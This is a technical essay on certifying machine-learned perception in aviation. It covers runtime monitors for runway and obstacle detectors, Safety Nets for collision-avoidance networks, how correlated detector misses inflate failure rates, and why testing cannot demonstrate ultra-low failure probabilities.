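The simplest monitors check only whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain (ODD), without using the detector's output. Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built one for the landing pad problem. Their detector, a small network based on the YOLOv7 object detector, searches camera images for people on the ground. Its ODD covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and certain areas of an airfield.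 The monitor takes these values from position and motion sensors rather than from the camera, so image features that cause the network to make errors are unlikely to affect the monitor.

In October 2022, the team flew a six-rotor drone over Cochstedt airport in Germany, with mannequins in place of people. They recorded 6,993 images on twelve flights, then picked 587 at random and labelled them by hand. Across all flights, the detector's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 0.74 and its recall was 0.51. When the researchers kept only the images taken within the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

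These gains show that the limits on height, speed and angle matter, but they would be smaller in service. The researchers deliberately flew half of the flights outside the ODD, at the wrong height, too fast, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, and an operator would try to avoid such conditions. They also filtered the images after the flights, without connecting the monitor to the autopilot, and do not report what share of the images the filter removed.

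Even within the ODD, the detector missed 13 percent of the mannequins, and a monitor that checks only the operating conditions cannot catch these misses. Suppose an air taxi stays within the ODD on 99 landings out of 100. Even if the detector missed everyone on the remaining landing, the monitor would flag only about 7 percent of all the people missed, so its miss rate in the formula would be about 93 percent.

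DLR's second monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and edge content. For the last flight, the team simulated blur by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 on that flight and at least 0.1 in the other images, so a threshold between these values would separate the two groups perfectly. This is encouraging for this kind of blur, though a slightly dirty lens would be a harder test.

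### Checking the output against the runway's shape

To catch errors within the ODD, a monitor has to examine the output itself. The network's own confidence is not enough, because it can be high even when the output is wrong on unfamiliar images. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) combines that confidence with the designers' independent knowledge of where the runway corners are on the ground.

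The network marks the four runway corners in an image and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. Training penalizes it heavily for errors much larger than the standard deviation it predicted, and also penalizes it for predicting large standard deviations everywhere. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four marked corners. It calculates where the runway corners should appear in the image from that position and orientation, and compares those points with the network's marks.

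The differences are called residuals. In simplified form, the monitor divides each residual r by the predicted standard deviation σ, squares the result and adds up the eight coordinates:

T = Σ (r / σ)²

If the marks are roughly right, some position of the aircraft fits them all and T is small. If the network marks the far end of the runway much too close, no position fits all four corners and T is large. The method adapts one that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal.

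The researchers trained on 10,093 images from LARD, a public dataset of runway approaches, and validated on 1,261. The network they tested with the monitor had a mean error of 0.80 pixels. They then simulated a fault in which the network misplaces the corners by 184 metres, modelled on an error they had seen it make. In their plot, the values of T for faulty and normal cases are clearly separate. They give neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate, so the experiment does not supply a number for the formula. It also covers only one type and size of error, and that error is very large.

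### What the geometry can't reveal

The four corners give eight measured coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves only two independent checks. Many combinations of errors therefore go undetected. If all four marks shift together to the right, the software can fit them by estimating that the aircraft points slightly farther left than it does. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor gets weaker as the errors at the corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

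One of the most dangerous errors the network can make is to mark a parallel runway with the same dimensions. The four corners fit together perfectly, so the monitor accepts a position that is wrong by the distance between the runways. The monitor also accepts a wrong position if the network marks any other rectangle of the right proportions, because a runway half as long and half as wide looks just like the expected one from twice the distance. Comparing the position with satellite navigation could catch such errors if the satellite position is accurate enough to tell the runways apart.

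Raising the threshold for T reduces false alarms but increases misses. With two independent checks and normally distributed errors, the probability that T exceeds a threshold t when nothing is wrong is e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 gives one false alarm in 100 images. An approach with 1,200 images would have about twelve, so the system couldn't drop its guidance at every alarm.

If every alarm ends the guidance, the designer needs a false alarm rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per image and a threshold of about 33 to limit false losses of guidance to one approach in 10,000. Since T grows with the square of the error, an error has to be only about 1.9 times as large to reach the higher threshold. In theory, the designer can therefore eliminate nearly all false alarms with little loss of sensitivity to errors.

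The calculation assumes that the predicted standard deviations are correct. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20 percent. Without that correction, the system with a threshold of 33 would lose guidance on roughly one approach in 70 rather than one in 10,000. If the standard deviations are too large, the monitor misses more errors. The researchers say slight underconfidence is preferable because it keeps the monitor sensitive, but according to their own explanation of the test, underconfidence makes the monitor less sensitive.

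### Uncertainty on runway images

In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), mostly from Airbus, tried to get better uncertainty estimates without changing the detector. They froze the weights of a trained network that marks runway corners, then trained a small additional network to predict an ellipse around each marked corner that should contain the true corner 95 percent of the time. The detector's marks stay the same, so a developer who has already validated them does not need to validate them again.

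The researchers scaled the ellipses after training, using separate images that represent the intended operating conditions. On Airbus's internal landing dataset, the ellipses contained close to the intended share of true corners, and the predicted variance agreed well with the measured error. The estimated uncertainty in the aircraft's three-dimensional position was less accurate. At long range, the runway covers few pixels, and small image errors become large, uneven position errors. The calculation also assumes that the camera's alignment and optics are known perfectly.

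These checks compare shares between 1 and 99 percent. A false alarm rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ depends on much rarer errors, where the shape of the distribution matters more. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs on which the team marked people's joints, large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. The normal distribution fitted the runway data much better. The researchers attribute this to the simpler geometry and less varied images, but the checks don't show whether the distribution still fits at one error in ten million.

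Klushyn and colleagues also use the uncertainty to discard doubtful points before calculating a position, but this can disable another monitor, the geometric check. Three corners give only six coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves the check nothing to compare. On the photographs of people, 83 to 84 percent of the joints were kept. If a runway system kept the same share of corners, and the discards were independent, fewer than half of the images would retain all four. A runway system may keep a much larger share, because runway corners are easier to find than knees and ankles.

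The most important result for safety comes from a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport, in conditions unlike the training data. The detector failed in several images, and the ellipses did not consistently grow when it did. A navigation filter that used them would give too much weight to the camera just when the camera was unreliable. The fog both caused the detector's errors and made the warning unreliable, the same kind of shared cause that raised the figure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5 in the earlier example. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that safe use requires additional mechanisms, such as monitoring the inputs or comparing with other navigation sources.

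### Inspecting the network's internal features

A network may give a confident answer even when it has not found a runway in the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this inside the network, between its input and output. It interprets EASA's guidance as also asking for a monitor of the system's internal representation of the situation.

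Their network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, so the researchers used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns, or features, and to describe each patch as a combination of at most eight of them. Some features respond to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to haze, colour or ground texture.

To sort the features automatically, the researchers compared how often each one appeared in the four image sources of their dataset, LARDv2: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two collections of satellite images. A feature that appears about equally often in all four probably reflects the runway scene, while one that appears mostly in a single source probably reflects that source's visual style. They counted the most evenly distributed half of the features as relevant to the task, and found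 that these accounted for 82 percent of the influence on the network's output.

This percentage is weak evidence of quality. A second network, which the team trained without pretraining, had a share of 80 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the first network's, but its mean error on the test images was 7.4 pixels, against 4.4 for the first. The sorting also fails if the four sources have something irrelevant in common. For example, if all of them showed clear skies, a feature that responded to clear skies would count as relevant to the task.

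The monitor is a simple classifier trained to detect from the active features whether the image contains what the network needs. It uses only 34 of the 512 features, and 78 percent of those 34 belong to the relevant half. An engineer can therefore list the features the monitor uses, which is harder when the monitor is a second neural network.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means that it scores a randomly chosen acceptable image above a randomly chosen unacceptable one 96 percent of the time. AUROC does not measure how many images the monitor would wrongly accept or reject at a given threshold. As a rough guide, if the scores of both groups followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that rejected 5 percent of acceptable images would still accept about 20 percent of unacceptable ones, and a threshold that rejected only 1 percent would accept about 44 percent.

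The unacceptable images in this test were crops with all four runway corners out of view. The test therefore measures whether the monitor detects a missing runway, not whether it detects a corner that the network has misplaced. Misplaced corners are common. In half of the test images, the average corner error exceeded 1.9 pixels, and Valentin and colleagues warn that errors above two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path. An image with a clearly visible runway could activate all the right features even if the network misplaced a corner.

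This monitor and the geometric check could complement each other, because the monitor is meant to detect a missing runway and the geometric check is meant to detect corners that do not fit together. Neither would detect that the network had picked the wrong one of two parallel runways. Airports with parallel runways account for about 64 percent of LARDv2, so the researchers had to paint a small coloured square in the corner of the image to tell the network whether to use the left, right or centre runway.

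### Safety Nets

In collision avoidance systems, engineers can list every mistake the component will make before the aircraft flies. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), also from DLR, studies these systems, which take a few numbers describing two aircraft and output an instruction such as "climb" or "turn left". The designers of the ACAS X collision avoidance system calculated the best instruction for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The table is too big for current avionics. Even after designers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it takes up more than two gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

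A neural network can reproduce such a table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. To build a Safety Net, engineers run the trained network on every entry and store the correct answer from the table wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the system first checks this short list of corrections and uses the network's answer only if the current situation isn't on it. This makes the monitor's miss rate in the formula zero for every situation in the table.

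Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified open-source collision avoidance systems, HCAS, which avoids collisions by turning, and VCAS, which does so by climbing or descending. HCAS uses 40 networks, each covering 53,792 combinations of distance, bearing and relative heading. VCAS uses nine networks, each covering about 4.05 million combinations. The researchers trained networks of many shapes and found that those with three to five layers of 50 to 100 nodes each best balanced network size against the length of the list.

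With these designs, the networks got at least 97 percent of the entries right, which leaves at most about 1,600 corrections for an HCAS network. The complete Safety Net was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. Its answers matched the table at every point. A less accurate network would also match, but it would need a longer list of corrections. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it makes sense here because the network only has to memorise a table that is entirely in its training data.

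The guarantee applies only to the points in the table. VCAS covers 16,000 feet of relative altitude with 65 values, an average of one every 250 feet, and HCAS covers the full circle of bearings in steps that average nine degrees. Real aircraft are nearly always between these points. Rounding to the nearest point would produce the table's answer for that point, but engineers would still have to show that that answer suits the actual situation. An earlier study of Safety Nets verified regions instead of single points, though only for fixed speeds and for aircraft already at their closest approach.

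The simplified tables are also up to 10,000 times smaller than the full specifications of ACAS X, so the memory savings may not carry over to them. A Safety Net also reproduces any wrong instruction in the table.

The method works because the table contains the right answer for every input the engineers have to check, and a computer can check them all. No such table exists for camera images. Even the 128-pixel images in the runway-alignment study by Paul and colleagues allow about 10³⁰⁸ different pictures if each pixel can take 256 shades of grey. Nobody can list them all or say what the right answer to each would be. A list of the mistakes found in testing would be little help either, because the camera will almost never take exactly the same picture again. Matching similar pictures would require a rule for what counts as similar, and that rule could be wrong too.

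## Whether a trained model's mistakes can be treated as random failures

Nobody can list the images that a camera-based detector will get wrong, so engineers can only predict its errors by estimating how often they occur. Treating these errors like random hardware failures also means assuming that they are independent and occur at a constant rate, because the hardware calculations depend on both assumptions. A trained model can violate both even if its average failure rate is well defined.

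### A fixed model in changing weather

Pai's probability of failure is the total probability of the images the model gets wrong. Engineers cannot add up single images in practice, because they don't know how likely each picture is. They can group the inputs by condition instead:

P(failure) = Σ P(failure | condition) × P(condition)

*The missing link* (2021), which presents a template for safety arguments about perception in automated cars, applies this formula to conditions such as rain and lighting. The same calculation works for the component that warns of No Entry signs during taxiing. The component fails when it does not confirm a sign that is present, and its limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per sign. The figures below are invented.

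| Condition | Probability of failure | Share of signs at airport A | Share of signs at airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 70% |
| Rain | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% | 20% |
| Fog | 4 × 10⁻³ | 2% | 10% |
| **Average probability of failure** | | **1.1 × 10⁻⁴** | **4.5 × 10⁻⁴** |

With the same weights, the component meets its limit at airport A but reaches more than twice that limit at airport B. Fog affects 2 percent of the signs at airport A but causes 70 percent of the failures there.

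A model's error rate depends on the weather as much as on the model, but hardware failure rates also depend on the surroundings. A circuit board fails more often in a hot engine bay than in a cooled cabinet, so engineers state the conditions to which its failure rate applies.

Treating a model's mistakes as random failures also has a precedent in industrial safety. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) equates a classifier's error, averaged over its conditions of use, with the probability of failure on demand in the standard IEC 61508. That probability is the share of failures in an endless series of independently selected demands. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) adds that a reliability assessment should explicitly model how the system will be used.

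In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculate a single perception error rate for automated cars by adding errors caused by a poorly trained model to those caused by hardware faults, such as a memory bit flipped by radiation. They then multiply this rate by the probability that the car is in a traffic situation where an error would cause a collision. Using data from German motorways, they conclude that a car needs a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ to average a million hours between collisions.

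That multiplication assumes that perception errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in others. Heavy rain could both hide the car ahead and lengthen the braking distance, which would make the product too low. Calculating the product separately for each weather condition, as the paper's model allows, would remove part of this underestimate.

### Averages and combinations

Dependence between errors doesn't affect the average number of errors. Suppose the component fails on one sign in 10,000. Over a million signs, engineers should expect 100 failures, whether they are scattered across many airports or all involve one faded sign that crews pass every day. For the two signs on an average flight, adding the failure probabilities therefore gives a valid upper limit on the chance of at least one failure, even if the component tends to miss both signs together.

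The average failure rate does not show where the failures happen. If they all involve the same faded sign, crews at that airport have much less protection than average, and crews elsewhere have more.

When a failure requires several errors at once, dependence between the errors matters because the probability of failure depends on how often they coincide. For example, a monitor and a detector can fail together if they share a cause of failure. The confirmation rule in Pai's example also makes dependence matter, because the component fails only if the network misses the sign in at least seven of twelve images.

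### Misses that come in runs

Pai concedes that these twelve images of one scene are not independent. Faded paint that hides a sign in one image will still be there a tenth of a second later, so it can cause the network to miss the sign again, even though the network has no memory and one miss does not cause the next.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, make the same argument for cars. They say the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, so detections at nearby times are highly correlated. In one example, a detector that uses laser scans loses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light.

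Tracking software has to decide whether a car is still there when the detector misses it. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 5 percent, three in a row would cut the calculated probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. When Motro and Ghosh allow for misses that persist, the probability after three misses is still 0.875. This change improved tracking with all three detectors they tested, which is good evidence that misses cluster, but it does not give engineers a correlation they could use for runway signs.

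Some misses are isolated. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines cases where a detector misses an object in one frame but detects it in the frames just before and after. The 12-image rule handles these well. A real detector probably produces both isolated and persistent misses, and its average miss rate does not show the proportion of each.

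The length of runs of misses can matter far more than the average miss rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each image has an independent miss probability of 0.1, the probability of missing 14 given images in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. If the average is still 0.1 but each miss is followed by another 90 percent of the time, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 1 in 40.

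In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) use this kind of model to test driving software in a simulator. Their model switches between detecting and missing an object, and they set the average share of time it spends in each state separately from how long it stays there on average. They argue that losing an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error.

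### The 12-image rule with correlated misses

A beta-binomial model shows how clustering affects the 12-image rule. Each sign a taxiing aircraft passes gets its own miss probability, which is low for a bright sign in clear weather and high for a faded one in fog. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the twelve images of any one sign are independent given that sign's probability. The probability of exactly k misses is

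P(k misses) = C(12, k) × B(k + α, 12 − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The average miss probability is α / (α + β), and the correlation between any two images of the same sign is 1 / (α + β + 1). With α = 0.9 and β = 8.1, both equal 0.1.

Keeping the average at 0.1 and varying only the correlation gives these results:

| Correlation between images | Probability of failing to confirm the sign | Multiple of the limit |
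|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 × 10⁻² | 220 |
| 1 (all hits or all misses) | 0.1 | 500 |

The component reaches its limit at a correlation of about 0.011. At a correlation of 0.1, it fails on about 8 signs in 1,000.

A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme, and weather alone could produce it. Suppose the network misses a sign in 5 percent of images in clear weather and 30 percent in rain, and a fifth of the signs are in rain. The average miss probability is again 0.1. Even if all images are independent within each kind of weather, the component fails on 3.9 percent of the signs in rain, or 0.8 percent of all signs. An engineer who put the average of 0.1 into the binomial formula would get a failure rate 150 times too low.

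The result also doesn't depend much on the beta distribution. Another model switches between hits and misses, with runs of misses that average two images, compared with 1.1 for independent misses at the same overall rate. In that model, the component fails on about 1.1 percent of signs.

A faster camera would take more images of nearly the same scene, so it would improve safety less than the independence assumption implies. Under independence, taking 24 images in the same 1.2 seconds and requiring 12 detections would cut the failure probability almost 600-fold, to 9 × 10⁻⁸. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1, however, about 3 signs in 1,000 have a miss probability above one half. Even an unlimited number of images would not confirm those signs if detections are required in half of them, so the failure probability could not fall below about 15 times the limit.

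The independence assumption matters even more when the target is strict. With independent images, a miss probability of 0.02 seemed low enough to meet the limit of one failure in a billion signs. With a correlation of 0.1, the same network fails on about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, more than half a million times the limit.

### How conservative Pai's requirements are

Pai's main defence is that he uses independence only to set requirements, not to verify them. This answers the charge that his method would approve an unsafe component, as long as the verification can detect a failure rate of 8 signs in 1,000.

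Every row of the table above lies between always being right and always being wrong, yet most rows exceed the limit. He therefore can't conclude that the requirements are the tolerable worst case just because random behaviour also lies between those extremes. For a network that misses one image in ten, assuming independent misses is close to the most favourable choice, because the component fails only when many misses coincide, and positive correlation makes that more likely.

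Pai also argues that his analysis is conservative because his example has a single channel with no backup, which leads to a stricter limit for the component than a design with redundancy would. That may justify calling the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit conservative, but it doesn't justify saying the same of the next step, where he converts that limit into a miss probability per image.

If the correlation is 0.1, the miss probability has to be about 0.009 to meet the limit, rather than the 0.124 allowed if errors are independent. The developer would then need a recall of 99.1 percent instead of the 90 percent that Pai specifies. A team that trained its network to 90 percent might not discover that it was far from good enough until it tested the finished component at the end of the project. The binomial formula would be more useful as a first filter, because a network that fails the requirement under independence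 will almost certainly fail it under positive correlation. Passing is only weak evidence that the network would meet the requirement with correlated errors.

The formula also assumes that the miss probability is the same in all twelve images, which is a conservative assumption. The aircraft moves from 85 to about 66 metres from the sign while the camera takes the images, so the sign appears larger and should become easier to detect. If the images were otherwise independent, unequal miss probabilities with the same average of 0.1 would make seven or more misses less likely than the formula predicts.

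### What the ODD has to record

An ODD that only lists clear weather, rain and fog as permitted conditions covers both airports in the first table, even though their failure rates differ by a factor of four. The ODD also has to record how often each condition occurs for a failure rate to be meaningful.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, require a learned component's operational design domain (ODD) to include the ranges and distributions of its operating parameters. They want it to be more detailed than the description of the whole system's operating conditions, because developers use it to check whether their data are representative and to estimate how well the model generalises. Under EASA's objective DA-03, as they quote it, applicants should define the parameters and trace them to those of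 the system, but the objective doesn't mention the frequencies of their values.

The frequency of each parameter is not enough to estimate the failure rate if the parameters are related. Suppose 20 percent of landings take place in rain and 10 percent at dusk, and the detector fails mainly when both occur together. If rain and dusk are unrelated, the combination occurs on 2 percent of landings. If it always rains at dusk, the combination occurs on 10 percent, and the failure rate is about five times higher. The ODD therefore needs to include the frequencies of combinations, at least those that make the detector perform much worse.

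*The missing link* suggests weather bureaus as a source of data on rain, visibility and sunlight, and notes that the figures will vary with geography. Engineers would have to weight these records by when and where the aircraft lands. For example, fog at four in the morning hardly matters at an airport that opens at six. Frequencies for faded paint, dirty lenses or reflections from wet concrete would be harder to find, because nobody routinely records them.

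Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that a list of conditions can ever be sufficient. Developers usually decide how many images they want of each kind and then collect whatever is convenient. The images within each kind are not a random sample, so they can differ from the images the model receives in use in ways that nobody thought to list. As evidence, Goldman and Tsotsos note that classifiers trained on the standard image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did much worse on new test sets that researchers assembled by the same process as the originals.

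Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception when a fixed process generates the images. A hospital could collect every X-ray it takes in a year, and if its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection would serve as a random sample of them. Aviation can come closer to such a sample than most fields. An airline could carry the camera on normal flights, unconnected to the aircraft's systems, and record every approach and taxi. The recordings would represent that airline's routes in that period, and someone would still have to justify applying them to another airline.

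### Drift and inputs outside the ODD

The conditions may change after approval. If the share of signs in fog at airport A rose from 2 to 5 percent, and the share in clear weather fell by the same amount, the average probability of failure would rise from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The component would exceed its limit although nothing in it had changed. Pai accepts this and treats the miss probability as constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

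Engineers can correct for this kind of drift if the aircraft or the airline records the conditions. They put the new frequencies into the formula and keep the old failure probability for each condition. They cannot do this when a new condition appears. If an airport replaces its painted signs with illuminated ones, engineers have no measured failure probability for the new signs, and the old average does not account for them.

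Hardware failure rates change too, but wear usually affects parts of different ages at different times. A new sign design affects every aircraft that taxis past it from the first day. The same could happen to a runway detector when an airline opens a route to an airport with unusual markings, or when a manufacturer starts fitting a different camera.

Inputs outside the ODD add a separate term to the calculation:

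P(failure) = P(inside) × P(failure | inside) + P(outside) × P(failure | outside)

Suppose one sign in 1,000 at airport A is partly covered by snow, a condition the ODD excludes, and the component misses half of these signs. These misses add 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability of failure, bringing it to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, or three times the limit. The rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ measured inside the ODD is still correct, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the failures.

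Engineers rarely know how often a network fails outside its ODD, so a cautious approach is to assume that it always does. The rate of undetected exits from the ODD then has to stay within what remains of the limit, here 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. If one sign in 1,000 is outside the ODD, the aircraft would have to recognise about 91 percent of these cases and tell the crew that the warning is unavailable. The recognised cases would then count towards the safety objective for loss of the function.

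This calculation still needs an estimate of how often the aircraft leaves the ODD in unforeseen ways. *The missing link* gives an example from road traffic. A US classification of pre-crash situations covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the remaining 0.6 percent could be a basis for the allowance for unlisted hazards. This assumes that crash data from human drivers apply to automated driving, which is doubtful for a learned detector because it may fail on scenes that people find easy and that therefore rarely appear in crash records.

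### Measuring the correlation

To measure how misses cluster, testers need complete image sequences, in order, with a record of whether the network detected the sign in each image. A set of unrelated images can provide the average miss probability but not the correlation between misses. Testers also need an independent source for the signs' locations, such as an airport map. If they use the detector to find suitable footage, they will leave out the signs that it always misses.

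They can then count the misses in each sequence and compare the variance of these counts with the binomial prediction. For n images with an average miss probability p and a correlation ρ,

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With twelve images and p = 0.1, independence gives a variance of 1.08. If the testers find 2.27, the correlation is about 0.1.

A single correlation figure is not enough, though, because a few very hard signs can make the component dangerous without raising the correlation much. Suppose the network always misses 1.5 of every 10,000 signs and has the same, independent miss probability for all the others, with an overall average of 0.1. The component is then at its limit with a correlation of only 0.0014. In the beta-binomial model, it reached its limit at 0.011, eight times as high. Testers therefore also need to count how often sequences have seven or more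 misses, and to examine the signs involved.

The sequences should include the same signs on different days and many different signs in the same weather. If a particular sign is missed on different days, the airport may be able to repaint it, but if the network misses many signs in the same weather, the developer may have to improve the network or narrow the ODD. Similarly, *The missing link* treats errors in successive frames as independent in rain, but not when a reflective car causes the same problem in every frame. Independence in rain is plausible only if the rain is about equally heavy throughout the data, because a downpour will affect all twelve images.

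The number of different signs or runways can limit this analysis more than the number of images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) divides a dataset by runway, because images of the same runway are too similar to split at random, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 others for validation. The validation images could show how a detector's errors vary along an approach, but five runways are far too few to estimate how often it will meet a runway that it misses in every image.

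## Whether testing can show that the target is met

Because misses cluster, a tester cannot use the average miss rate on single images to work out how often the finished component fails. The tester can instead run the component on many separate encounters and count the failures. An airline could collect enough encounters for the No Entry alert in a few months, but no test programme could collect enough for a catastrophic failure condition.

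### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability that the component fails on one trial, for example one taxi operation past a No Entry sign. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. For 95 percent confidence, a component exactly at its limit should have only a 5 percent chance of getting through the whole test:

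e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

The number of failure-free trials needed is therefore about 3 divided by the target rate. The limit of 2 in 10,000 that Pai uses requires about 15,000 taxi operations. An airline whose aircraft pass 200 No Entry signs a day could record that many in 75 days, though repeated passes of the same few signs would provide much less evidence than passes of different ones.

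Showing by testing that a limit of 10⁻⁷ per landing is met requires 30 million landings, or 82 years at 1,000 landings a day. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour requires 3 billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night.

The test also often fails components that meet the limit. A component that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22 percent chance of completing 15,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a component needs a failure rate of about one-sixtieth of the limit.

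### After a failure

A component that fails once may still be within its limit, but the tester needs more trials to show it. The calculation uses the probability of at most one failure, e^(−np) × (1 + np). Setting this to 0.05 gives np = 4.74, so one failure raises the number of trials required by 58 percent.

| Failures in the test | Trials needed for 2 in 10,000 | Trials needed for one in 10 million |
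|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | 23,700 | 47 million |
| 2 | 31,500 | 63 million |
| 3 | 38,800 | 78 million |
| 10 | 84,800 | 170 million |

The tester has to choose the row before the test begins. Suppose the plan was 15,000 trials without a failure, one failure occurs, and the tester extends the test to 23,700 trials. A component exactly at its limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent. Further extensions would raise it again.

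If the developers retrain the network to remove the failure, they create a new function, and the old successes are no longer evidence about it. They can replay the recorded encounters through the new network, but those recordings have influenced its development. Durand and colleagues propose telling developers only the general characteristics of a failure and withholding the images, so that nobody can train on them. Even with fresh recordings for each test, a team that submits 14 models in a row, all exactly at the limit, has about an even chance that at least one passes.

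### Software that must almost never fail

Researchers worked through this problem for conventional software in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, treat a program much as Pai treats a network, as fixed but exposed to unpredictable inputs. If it receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability of a failure within t hours is

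P = 1 − e^(−Ktp)

For a system that processes ten inputs a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per ten-hour flight allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A tester would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a system that just met this limit fail once. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then examine two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as its developers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the limit, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

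The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². At one input per second, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

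Testers cannot show that versions fail independently when failures are very rare, either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low. The same problem affects a design that relies on agreement between several neural networks.

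Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion from debugging records. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

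They consider a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour a reasonable requirement for one critical system among many, since it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about one chance in ten of a single such failure over 30 years. They also think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat the other risks numerically. But they argue that nobody can show that complex software meets the requirement.

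### What has changed since 1993

Later papers mostly repeat this conclusion. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but finds that the limit is too high for avionics in practice. Littlewood, his earlier co-author and Bishop have all worked at the same London research centre, so their opinions are not independent, but anyone can check the arithmetic. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

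Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. Butler and Finelli noted that a system with few inputs is easier to test if the tests can run faster than the inputs arrive in service. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their estimate of a million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls handle many inputs a second.

A runway detector also processes many images a second, but it is used for only one approach per flight. If it keeps no memory from one flight to the next, many computers can test it on recorded approaches in parallel. Thirty million approaches of two minutes each are a million hours of video, which 1,000 computers could process in six weeks at normal speed. The obstacle is collecting video of 30 million real approaches, each with a reliable record of where the runway was.

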